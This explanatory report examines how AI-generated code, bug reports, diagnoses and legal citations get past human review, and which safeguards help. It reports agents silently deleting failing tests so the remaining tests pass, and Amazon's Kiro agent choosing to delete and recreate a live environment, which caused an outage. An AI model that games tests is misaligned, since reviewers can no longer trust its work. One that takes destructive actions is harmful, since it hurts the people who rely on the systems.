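A change often starts with a request in plain language, such as "add a discount for large orders". An AI *agent*, which can edit files and run commands as well as generate text, writes the code. The agent or the programmer who instructed it then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the change into the team's shared code. If the change passes automated tests, another programmer reads it and approves it, asks for corrections or rejects it. The team merges an approved change and deploys it to the systems customers use. Monitoring software then checks for crashes and slowdowns, and the team can reverse a change that causes them.

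An error can get through every one of these stages. Suppose a shop wants to take 10% off orders over $100, excluding delivery. The agent misreads the request and includes delivery. It also writes a test that checks whether a $120 order with free delivery gets $12 off, and the code passes. A customer who buys $95 of goods with $8 delivery then wrongly gets a discount, because the total is $103. The same model wrote the code and the test, so passing the test is not a check in the sense used here. A reviewer who compared the code with the shop's rule could catch the error, but one who only read the code to see whether it made sense probably would not. Monitoring would also miss the error because nothing crashes.

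An agent can also get past a failing test by deleting it. In his foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the software writer Gene Kim lists "silently deleted tests" among the problems he has seen AI cause, along with broken functions and deleted customer-facing data. If an agent deletes the only failing test, all the remaining tests pass. The pull request shows the deletion, but a reviewer has to notice it among the other changes.

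Human review is much harder to expand than automated testing, which a team can increase by paying for more computers. When agents write most of the code, changes therefore pile up in the review queue described earlier.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of one company, provides the most detailed measurements of this. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to double their productivity, measured by pull requests merged per month. They reached the target in the tenth month, by which time the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

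| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from about 11% to about 32%, and the number of unreviewed pull requests therefore rose about ninefold. The typical change was also larger.

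The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers may have read this code carefully and found nothing that needed comment, or they may have read it hastily because they had twice the load.

Automated reviews made up for much of the missing human review, but a bot built on the same model that wrote the code might make the same mistake about the discount rule and approve the error.

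The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after merging. This is the best evidence that all this did little harm, and a manager could reasonably conclude that much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary. But a flat rate on three times as many changes still means about three times as many reversals, and a team reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem. The measurements ended in April 2026, only months after the steepest rise in AI-written code, so they would miss errors that take a long time to surface. Bug-fix pull requests per developer also grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times against 1.8), but the researchers had no data showing whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new.

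The target seems to have contributed little to the extra output. Output barely moved when the company announced the target, then rose as each developer started using AI and kept using it. The researchers cautiously estimate that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5 times. The move to automated review, however, reached everyone at once, around the time of the announcement. The target may have encouraged that move, but a study of one company and one date cannot separate the target's effect from those of other changes that summer. The company gave its engineers unlimited use of commercial AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than most firms should expect.

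### Unreviewed changes in public projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests within the same projects on GitHub, a site where many projects develop their code in public. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. People who took part often gave the agent further instructions instead of judging the change separately. A count of human comments can therefore make it look as if somebody evaluated a change when they were only giving the agent instructions.

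*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that a person had produced with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. The share rose to about 87% for contributors with no ownership of the code they were changing, although one might expect their work to be checked most closely. By contrast, only 1.3% of pull requests that an AI produced alone closed without any comment or review from the project's contributors.

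One explanation is that a human name on a change reassures people, much as lawyers signed briefs because they trusted the colleague who drafted them. Another is that many GitHub projects have a single active programmer, with nobody else to ask for a review. The 1.3% also fits poorly with Duma's finding that most AI-generated pull requests get no review. The two studies sorted pull requests differently, and a passing comment counted in one but might not count as a review in the other. The percentages therefore deserve less weight than the studies' shared finding that a large amount of AI-assisted code enters public projects without review by a second person.

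*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) suggests that projects choose which agent-written changes to review by how risky they seem. The projects it studied, which all merge some changes without review, left 25% of agents' bug fixes unreviewed, 41% of their refactorings (rewrites meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged) and 69% of their tests. For changes written by people, the figure was between 8% and 14% for every type. The study also found that the share of agent-written changes going unreviewed was falling.

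This is a sensible use of limited attention, since a bad test cannot by itself break anything for a customer. But later changes also have to pass that test. In the shop example, a reviewer who skipped the agent's test would not notice that it doesn't include an order with a delivery charge, and every later version of the code with the same mistake would also pass.

Measurements of review time seem to conflict. In *3100 Opinions*, agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every month studied. LinearB's *AI in software development* reports that agents' pull requests waited 17.6 hours for a review to begin, compared with 3.4 hours for unassisted work, and that only 32.7% merged within 30 days, compared with 84.4%. LinearB sells software for managing programming teams, so its figures need independent confirmation. Both results could be true, because time to merge is measured only for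 changes that merge. A team that quickly approved agents' easy changes and left the rest waiting would produce this pattern.

Review by an AI does not seem to guarantee that agents' code will be merged easily. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot reviewer and found that pull requests that bots wrote and Copilot reviewed were 21.5% less likely to merge at any given moment. These pull requests may have been of lower quality, or people may have been too busy to deal with them.

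### Defects and failed releases

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, measures the instability of software delivery by how many deployments need an immediate repair and how many are unplanned responses to an incident. In its 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% increase in instability and a 1.5% decrease in throughput. DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July 2025, and this time those who had adopted AI more fully reported that their teams delivered more changes, but that delivery was still less stable.

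DORA found no sign that AI adoption softened the effects of instability, which harms products and raises people's risk of burnout. It was testing the argument, made by some programmers, that failures matter less when AI lets a team fix them quickly.

The survey is weaker evidence on why releases fail. Respondents described their own teams at a single point in time, and DORA's adoption score combines how often they turn to AI, how much they rely on it and how much they trust it. The score therefore can't show whether the instability comes from faults in AI-written code or from people who trust that code more and check it less. The survey also came early in the spread of AI agents, which 61% of respondents said they never used.

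DORA's interviews offer some support for time pressure as an explanation. One interviewee said managers now expected more work sooner, so that "deadlines and projects are on a shorter time crunch". Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget there is always pressure to move faster and "then stability kind of comes second". These are informed opinions, but DORA did not measure whether teams with shorter deadlines had more failures.

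*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, 2025) compared GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with similar projects that did not. Output rose sharply at first, but the gain faded. According to the summary in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), warnings from *static analysis* tools, which inspect code for likely faults without running it, rose by 30%, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 41%. Both stayed higher. The added warnings and complexity were major reasons later work slowed down.

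*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) examined what happened when projects adopted agents, separating projects that already used an AI assistant from those that did not.

| Change after adopting an agent | First AI tool in the project | Project already used an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
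| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

Projects in the last column got more complicated code without a clear gain in speed. Complicated code is not necessarily wrong, and a warning may be harmless. *A Few Pages of Markdown* also notes that some controlled studies found no significant increase in security flaws. But accepting complicated code makes every later change to it slower to review.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) is more pessimistic. It reports that volume rises and quality falls at every later stage of development, and presents this as a counterpoint to DORA's view that good engineering practices offer protection. Faros sells analytics to software companies, and the results of the independent studies are more mixed.

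### Felt speed and measured speed

A manager who overestimates how much time AI saves may set deadlines that leave none for review. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that studies AI capabilities, ran a trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster.

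Suppose a task takes ten hours without AI. A manager who relied on the programmers' impression might allow eight hours with it, but by METR's measurement the work would take nearly twelve. Review usually comes last, so it is an obvious step to cut short when time runs out. METR did not study whether anyone cuts it short for this reason.

The 19% slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI (plausible range: 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new participants were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both ranges include no effect, but METR believes the true speedup is probably larger because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that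 AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Programmers' impressions may therefore be more accurate than they were in early 2025. METR still warns that self-reported speedups can be quite unreliable, and the time a task takes doesn't measure how well anyone checked the result. Some participants told METR that the quality of their finished work, including how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI.

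### Amazon's outages

Amazon pressed its programmers to use AI, then suffered outages that some of its own documents linked to AI. The company disputes much of that link.

Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TelecomLive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes a memo that steered engineers to the company's own tool, Kiro. People Matters reported that another internal document told teams to set "clear adoption and engagement targets" but warned them of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can distort behaviour once it becomes a target. One employee told The Guardian that the pressure to use AI had led to "worse quality code, but also just more work for everyone". A weekly-use target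 has the same weakness as the quota of 200 queries described earlier.

The first disputed outage came in mid-December 2025. Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let Kiro make certain changes, and that the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a service that shows customers their cloud costs. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates Amazon's reply to about 20 February. In it, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access permissions, and said that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it.

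The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action and wrong permissions can let it carry the action out. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But an agent can delete a working system without hesitating as a person might, so a second approval matters more when an agent is acting. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to *production*, the live systems that customers use, which suggests that somebody could previously get such access without a colleague's approval.

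In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers could not pay or see prices. Amazon attributed the failure to a faulty software deployment. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that it was one of four serious incidents in a week. A briefing note for a meeting about the site's reliability listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

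On 11 March Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The reply does not fully contradict the note, because it covers incidents from about one week, while the note described a pattern over several months. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code, as when an engineer types a command on an AI's advice.

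By Amazon's account, at least one incident included a commission error. Opening the source behind the AI's advice might not have prevented it, because the wiki was out of date. The engineer would have needed to compare the advice with the system as it was then, or ask someone who maintained it. Amazon said the underlying cause had nothing to do with AI, because its systems had let one engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have, but this explains the size of the outage better than it explains the mistake.

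Amazon and the press also disagree about what changed afterwards. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who called the meeting, wrote in the briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon said reports that engineers using AI faced new approval requirements were false. Treadwell may have described a plan that the company dropped or limited, but neither side has published enough to settle the question. CNBC, cited by Roytburg, reported that Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site. Amazon has confirmed only one new approval step, the mandatory peer review introduced after the December outage.

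There is little evidence that haste or overwork caused the outages. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because of job cuts. Amazon denies that the cuts caused the rise in outages. In its two public replies, it did not say who reviewed the changes or how long the reviewers had, so the replies cannot be used to test either claim.

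### Unchecked bug reports at curl

People who skip a check at Amazon work for the company that suffers the outage, but outsiders who send unchecked reports to a software project can leave the project to deal with all the consequences.

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs inside phones, cars and a great many other devices. From April 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws, with help from HackerOne, a company that runs such schemes. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the payments would stop on 31 January 2026. During 2025 the project had received a growing flood of AI-written reports describing flaws that did not exist.

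Suppose a valid report earns $1,000 and an unchecked AI report has a 1% chance of being valid. Each unchecked report is then worth an average of $10 to its sender, who may need only a few minutes to produce it. The sender loses almost nothing when a report is wrong, and so has little financial reason to check it first. If the project's developers need an hour to assess each report, they spend 100 hours, on average, for every real flaw they learn about.

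According to LWN, Stenberg tried to give senders a reason to check their reports. He added a question asking whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough. Ending the payments removed the reward for sending reports that might be wrong, but it also meant careful researchers were no longer paid.

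In April 2026, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the false reports had stopped being a problem. The project had returned to HackerOne in March, and 15% to 16% of reports now described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024. Almost all the reports still showed signs of AI use.

Ending the payments may have driven away the people who sent junk, but AI tools were also getting better at finding real flaws. Stenberg asked other projects on social media whether they had noticed the same trend, and developers from more than 20 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had. Curl's decision could not have changed the reports other projects received, so better tools are probably a large part of the explanation. Stenberg called the poll unscientific, and people who had seen the trend may have been more likely to answer.

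Better reports did not reduce the curl team's work. At a confirmation rate of 15%, the team still has to investigate between six and seven reports for each vulnerability, although more of the others now point to ordinary bugs. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever before and that by May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If a similar share was confirmed in both years, the number of real vulnerabilities would also have risen four to five times, and each of those needs a repair and a public warning as well as an assessment.

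## Safeguards that depend on people: rules, training, signatures and second readers

When an unchecked error comes to light, organisations usually ask staff to be more careful, through a stricter rule, training, a warning in the tool, a second reader or a signature. Each of these measures takes time or attention, which are scarce close to a deadline. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a summary of three case studies from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that organisational measures can reduce automation bias but that mishaps remain possible, especially when people are under stress. Experiments have compared several of these measures with doing nothing, but mostly without varying the time limit.

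### Telling people to verify

The easiest safeguard to introduce is a rule that people must check the output. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested such a rule with the simulated flights and monitoring aid described at the start. This time 144 students flew, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told a third of the crews that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and another third that they must. The last third also heard about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

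The order to verify made no significant difference. Crews ordered to verify followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews that could choose whether to verify, according to Skitka's report to NASA. With only 32 crews in each group, a modest benefit might have gone undetected. But if the students had obeyed the order, the figure would have been close to zero, because the correct reading was on the same screen. The word "Verify" had no effect either. It appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so the students couldn't use it to tell which ones to doubt.

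Sullivan & Cromwell, Ars Technica and Deloitte all had written rules of this kind. Their failures don't show that such rules are useless, because nobody reports the errors a rule led someone to catch. The experiment is better evidence, and it suggests that the word "must" adds little by itself.

### Training

Crews that learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, about a third fewer than crews that only knew they could verify. They did not miss fewer of the events that the aid failed to announce, probably because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas noticing an unannounced event means watching the gauges all the time. Similarly, a lawyer who has learned about fabricated citations can look up each one, but a doctor who has learned that AI summaries leave things out has no particular line to check.

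The students flew shortly after their training, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial of people with much more training, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

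The physicians given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). Both averages include three cases in which neither group received deliberately flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the other three.

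The trial shows that doctors remain vulnerable to flawed AI advice after 20 hours of training, even when they are free to ignore it. Because every physician had completed the training, the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30, in which case the course would have prevented more than half of the damage. To find out, researchers would have to train a random half of a group and then give everyone the same flawed advice. The comparison group had good AI advice, so the trial also can't show whether the physicians given flawed advice would have done better with no AI.

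Training may still help doctors in other ways. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from a language model if they receive AI-literacy training. But doctors can learn to use good advice better without getting better at rejecting bad advice, so a hospital that looked only at average scores could overestimate how well its training protects patients.

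Staff can train in advance, but the checks they learn still take time when a deadline is near. The lawyer in Kaur v. Desso knew that AI tools fabricate quotations, but he still filed some without checking them after losing three days to illness. More training on that risk would probably not have helped him.

### Warnings about a particular answer

A warning can direct people to the output they should check, which a general course cannot. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians who had trained in AI. They all assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and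 a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without warnings (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

The benefit could therefore be anything from slight to large. The trial also can't show which warning helped, because the same physicians received both. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since the accuracy notice was the same for good and bad recommendations, much like the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment.

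According to the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, three language models would each rate their confidence in a recommendation. The light would be red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above, and green only at 100%. One of the three raters was to be GPT-5.1, which also gave the advice. Suppose its usual accuracy is 80%, and it rates one of its own mistakes at 100% while the other two models give it 75% and 70%. The average is about 82%, so the light is orange. Without GPT-5.1's rating, the average would be 72.5%, and the light would be red.

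A light that misses too many errors can be worse than none, because people may take the absence of a warning as reassurance. In an invented example, a doctor with no light catches 40% of wrong recommendations. With the light, the doctor catches 80% of those marked red but only 20% of the others. If the light turns red for a share s of the wrong recommendations, the share that the doctor catches is

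0.8 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s)

The doctor catches 74% of the errors if the light marks nine in ten of them, but only 32% if it marks two in ten, which is fewer than with no light. In this example, the light has to mark more than a third of the errors for the doctor to catch more than without it. A red light on good advice does a different kind of harm, because the doctor may reject the advice or lose time confirming it.

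The trial probably tested the light in favourable conditions. The researchers had planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it hadn't made. In ordinary use it would rate its own mistakes, and other models might well make some of the same ones. A colour takes a second to read, so the light could be especially useful to someone with time to look up only a few items. The trial did not test that, because both groups had about 12 minutes per case.

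### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 online workers. Each worker saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace. Some workers immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or make a choice before seeing it, which they could then revise.

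The table shows which ingredient the workers removed when the AI was wrong.

| When workers saw the AI's suggestion | Followed the AI | Made another mistake | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| After choosing, waiting or asking | 48% | 26% | 27% |
| Never | – | – | 49% |

The delays more than tripled the share of correct choices, but workers without AI still did far better on the same questions. The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing first is better than just waiting. Average accuracy over all the questions was 57% with a delay and 56% without one, so an employer who tracked only the average would see no reason to slow people down.

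Workers tended to dislike the designs that helped them, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. The delays significantly helped workers who enjoy mental effort, but did not significantly help those who don't, when Buçinca and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if both the removed ingredient and its replacement were the best ones.

People will be tempted to switch off a safeguard before a deadline if they dislike it and it deliberately slows them down. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 30 citations would take 15 minutes, nearly enough time to look up four of them. Some evidence suggests that deciding before seeing the advice still helps when people are in a hurry. In Swaroop's puzzle experiment, people who did this agreed with flawed advice less often than those who didn't, under the same timers.

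The method is harder to apply to an AI draft, because people often ask for a draft to avoid writing their own. Before opening the draft, a doctor could still write down what to ask the patient. This might have exposed the missing question about pregnancy in Dartmouth's example, and it is one of the few measures here that could plausibly reduce omission errors. Buçinca's experiment did not test the method on written drafts.

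### When two readers fail together

A second reader seems to offer much better protection than a warning, because an error then has to get past two people. The chance that it does is

chance that the first reader misses it × chance that the second misses what the first missed

If the second reader misses everything that the first missed, the second reading achieves nothing.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to make either kind of error, even though both crew members had the job of monitoring the flight. On average, crews followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people had each followed that share independently, both would have followed the same wrong instruction only about 1.8 times out of six.

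Skitka's explanation is *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort as part of a group. Her report describes an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. But the crew experiment made the second person's job hard. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to tell the pilot in time. A lawyer who has a quiet hour to check a brief against a legal database is in a much better position.

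Two conscientious readers can also miss the same errors because some errors are hard for everybody to catch. Suppose half of the errors in a set of briefs are invented cases, which each reader misses 10% of the time, and half are altered quotations, which each misses 80% of the time. One reader misses 45% of all the errors. Two readers together miss 1% of the invented cases and 64% of the altered quotations, or about 33% overall. Multiplying 45% by 45% would have given an estimate of about 20%. The second reader catches little here because both readers are weak on quotations. Having one of them compare every quotation with its source would probably help more than a third general reading.

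A second reader is most useful when the first one's failure is a random slip. At the London practice, a member of staff noticed a false diabetes diagnosis but then saved the wrong version. A colleague could easily have caught the mistake, because the saved version mentioned a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". The review at Sullivan & Cromwell missed both AI errors and ordinary ones, which shows that having a second stage does not guarantee a careful check.

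Second reading also tends to suffer most from a deadline, because it comes last and any overrun in drafting shortens it. Requiring senior approval, as an Amazon executive reportedly planned for AI-assisted changes, brings in more expertise but gives more to review to people who are often already busy, so it works only if somebody takes other tasks away from them.

### Making somebody answerable

Making each person answerable is one possible remedy if shared responsibility makes people relax. In simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among both students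 and commercial pilots.

An employer can impose accountability but can't directly make people feel it. It is also unclear whether feeling accountable caused the pilots to check their instruments, since temperament or training may lead careful pilots to do both. The researchers made this comparison only after the experiment had failed to show an effect of imposed accountability.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a later, more encouraging experiment, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle with help from an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. The experiment was small. People also have plenty of reason to doubt an aid that is wrong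 40% of the time, so accountability may help less when a tool fails only once in 50 uses.

### What a signature promises

Courts have long held lawyers responsible for what they sign, and in 2026 several spelled out what a signature means for citations. The Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in *In re Representations by Signers of Filings*, replaced differing local orders on AI with one statewide rule. From 15 June, anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, promises that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". If the promise is false, a judge can impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal of the case. Local courts may no longer require people to disclose that they used AI. Losing that requirement may matter little, since people who sent reports to curl soon stopped admitting they had used AI when asked.

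The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would have signers state that they "reviewed the filing and verified its accuracy", including that the citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Unlike Florida's new promise, which concerns only whether the filing is accurate, this one also says that the signer checked it. A lawyer who filed 30 unchecked citations that all happened to be right would keep Florida's promise but break the Texas one. A court would rarely find out, because it would have little reason to investigate a brief with no errors.

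The Texas wording also covers the hardest errors to catch more clearly, because it mentions quotations and holdings. "Accurately cited" could be read to require only the right volume and page. The difference is important because 42% of the cases in Charlotin's database involve real authorities that do not support the point. The Texas court expected its rule to take effect on 1 October 2026, but Demir still described it as a proposal that month.

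Most of these promises bind only the person who signs. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would go further. Lawyers would have to verify that no authority they cite to a court is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context, and to instruct and supervise their assistants in the use of AI. Managing lawyers would have to make reasonable efforts to set policies on AI. These duties address the hand-offs behind many false citations, such as the clerk's unverified research in Lifetime Well. A policy could still fail, as those at Sullivan & Cromwell did. The consultation on the amendments closed on 6 August.

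Other courts have issued rules that apply only to AI-assisted work. Connecticut's judges told lawyers and people representing themselves to independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence produced by generative AI, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. In November 2026 a federal appeals court required human review of every filing that uses AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). A signer who doesn't know that a colleague used AI could easily overlook such a rule. The Florida and Texas rules avoid this problem because they apply to every filing.

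A columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) thought it "borders on absurd" to write into a rule that lawyers must cite real cases, since they already had that duty. Skitka's study supports the objection, because telling students that they must verify did not improve their results, and a new line in a rule is a similar instruction. But Florida's rule also sets out penalties, which the students did not face. It also clearly tells people without a lawyer about a duty they may not have known they had.

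None of these safeguards gives anyone more time. Signing takes a second whether or not the signer has looked anything up, so someone facing a tight deadline can still sign but may skip the check.

### Whether penalties deter

The penalties behind the signature have grown. The lawyers in Mata and their firm paid $5,000 in 2023. According to Demir, appellate courts now respond to unverified citations with fees, fines and referrals to the bar, which can discipline lawyers. Connecticut's judges have threatened sanctions that would end a case. The threat is powerful, but much of the loss would fall on a client who had no part in the citations. The milder Texas proposal would have judges try lesser sanctions before contempt or dismissal, or explain why lesser ones would not be enough.

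The earlier cost example shows how large a penalty might need to be. With the same chances that a citation is false, that a lookup exposes it and that anyone would otherwise discover it, a $20 lookup pays for itself if

0.02 × 0.9 × 0.25 × penalty > $20

so the lawyer's personal loss from a discovered error must exceed about $4,400. In the example it was $2,000. Raising the chance of discovery from 25% to about 56% would have the same effect without any increase in the penalty.

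A lookup costs $240 in the last hour before filing, so the loss would have to exceed about $53,000 to justify it. Fines in cases like Kaur have generally been between $1,500 and $15,000. Damage to a lawyer's reputation could cost far more than the fine, but the comparison suggests why a penalty that normally gets lawyers to check may fail just before a deadline.

A penalty also has no effect on a lawyer who thinks an error is impossible. Schwartz believed that ChatGPT could not invent a case, so he treated the 2% as zero, and no fine would have made the lookup seem worthwhile. Publicity about sanctions may work partly by teaching lawyers that fabrications happen. Few lawyers can still be unaware of this, so the benefit has probably faded.

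More than half of the cases in Charlotin's database by October 2026 dated from that year, which might suggest that penalties are not a strong deterrent. But wider AI use and closer scrutiny can raise the count even if penalties have made lawyers more careful. Demir also cites research in which fabricated citations did not consistently decline over eight generations of ChatGPT models, so newer models may not have lowered the count.

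The number of recorded cases is uncertain. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Charlotin listed 1,058 cases in the United States at the start of June 2026, while the legal database Lexis had attached warnings about suspected AI citations to 889 cases and Westlaw to 797.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves is somewhat more informative, because only lawyers can lose a licence. If harsher penalties had deterred lawyers in particular, their share of new cases should have dropped. Lawyers accounted for about 42% of all US cases in Pfefferkorn's data from October 2025. By June 2026 they accounted for about 40% of a much larger total, according to the UNC Law Library. These figures imply that lawyers made up roughly 39% of the cases added in between.

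This small drop is weak evidence against a large deterrent effect. It doesn't rule out a modest one, because the percentages are rounded, Pfefferkorn may have excluded some cases, and AI use may have grown faster among lawyers than among everyone else.

Researchers could run a better test in Florida. Several of its judicial circuits already required people to certify their citations before June 2026, while in the others the requirement was new. Researchers could take random samples of briefs from both groups of circuits, before and after 15 June, and look up every citation, so the result would not depend on which errors an opponent or a judge happened to notice. If certification works, false citations should have fallen more where the requirement was new. However, the local orders also required people to disclose AI use, and the end of that requirement could make the comparison less clear.

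## Safeguards built into the workflow: automatic checks, seeded errors and limits on release

Automatic checks and limits on release can stop some errors even when people are rushed or trust the tool too much. For example, a tired lawyer with a brief due that night may skip the required citation check, but a program can still look up every citation. Each safeguard covers only certain errors, and most still need a person to act on what they find.

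### Checking citations by machine

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how often ChatGPT invents case citations and evaluated a possible remedy. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. The share of invented citations was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These rates include real references attached to the wrong case name, but not altered quotations or misstated rulings.

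Newer models also put more citations into each document and cited less famous cases, which are harder to verify. Even if the number of citations stays at 30, a brief's chance of containing at least one invented citation is 31% at the 2024 rate and 87% at the GPT-5.1 rate, assuming the errors are independent. The comparison ends in late 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that an upgrade can make checking more necessary.

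Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short passages to test whether AI can find such errors. They took 1,000 from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were language models' statements of what a case had decided, which the researchers verified by hand. Five models then had up to 30 steps per passage to search for errors, using a free database of court opinions and the web. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the model Opus 4.8.

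| Type of error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| The quotation differs from the original | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case does not support the point | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |

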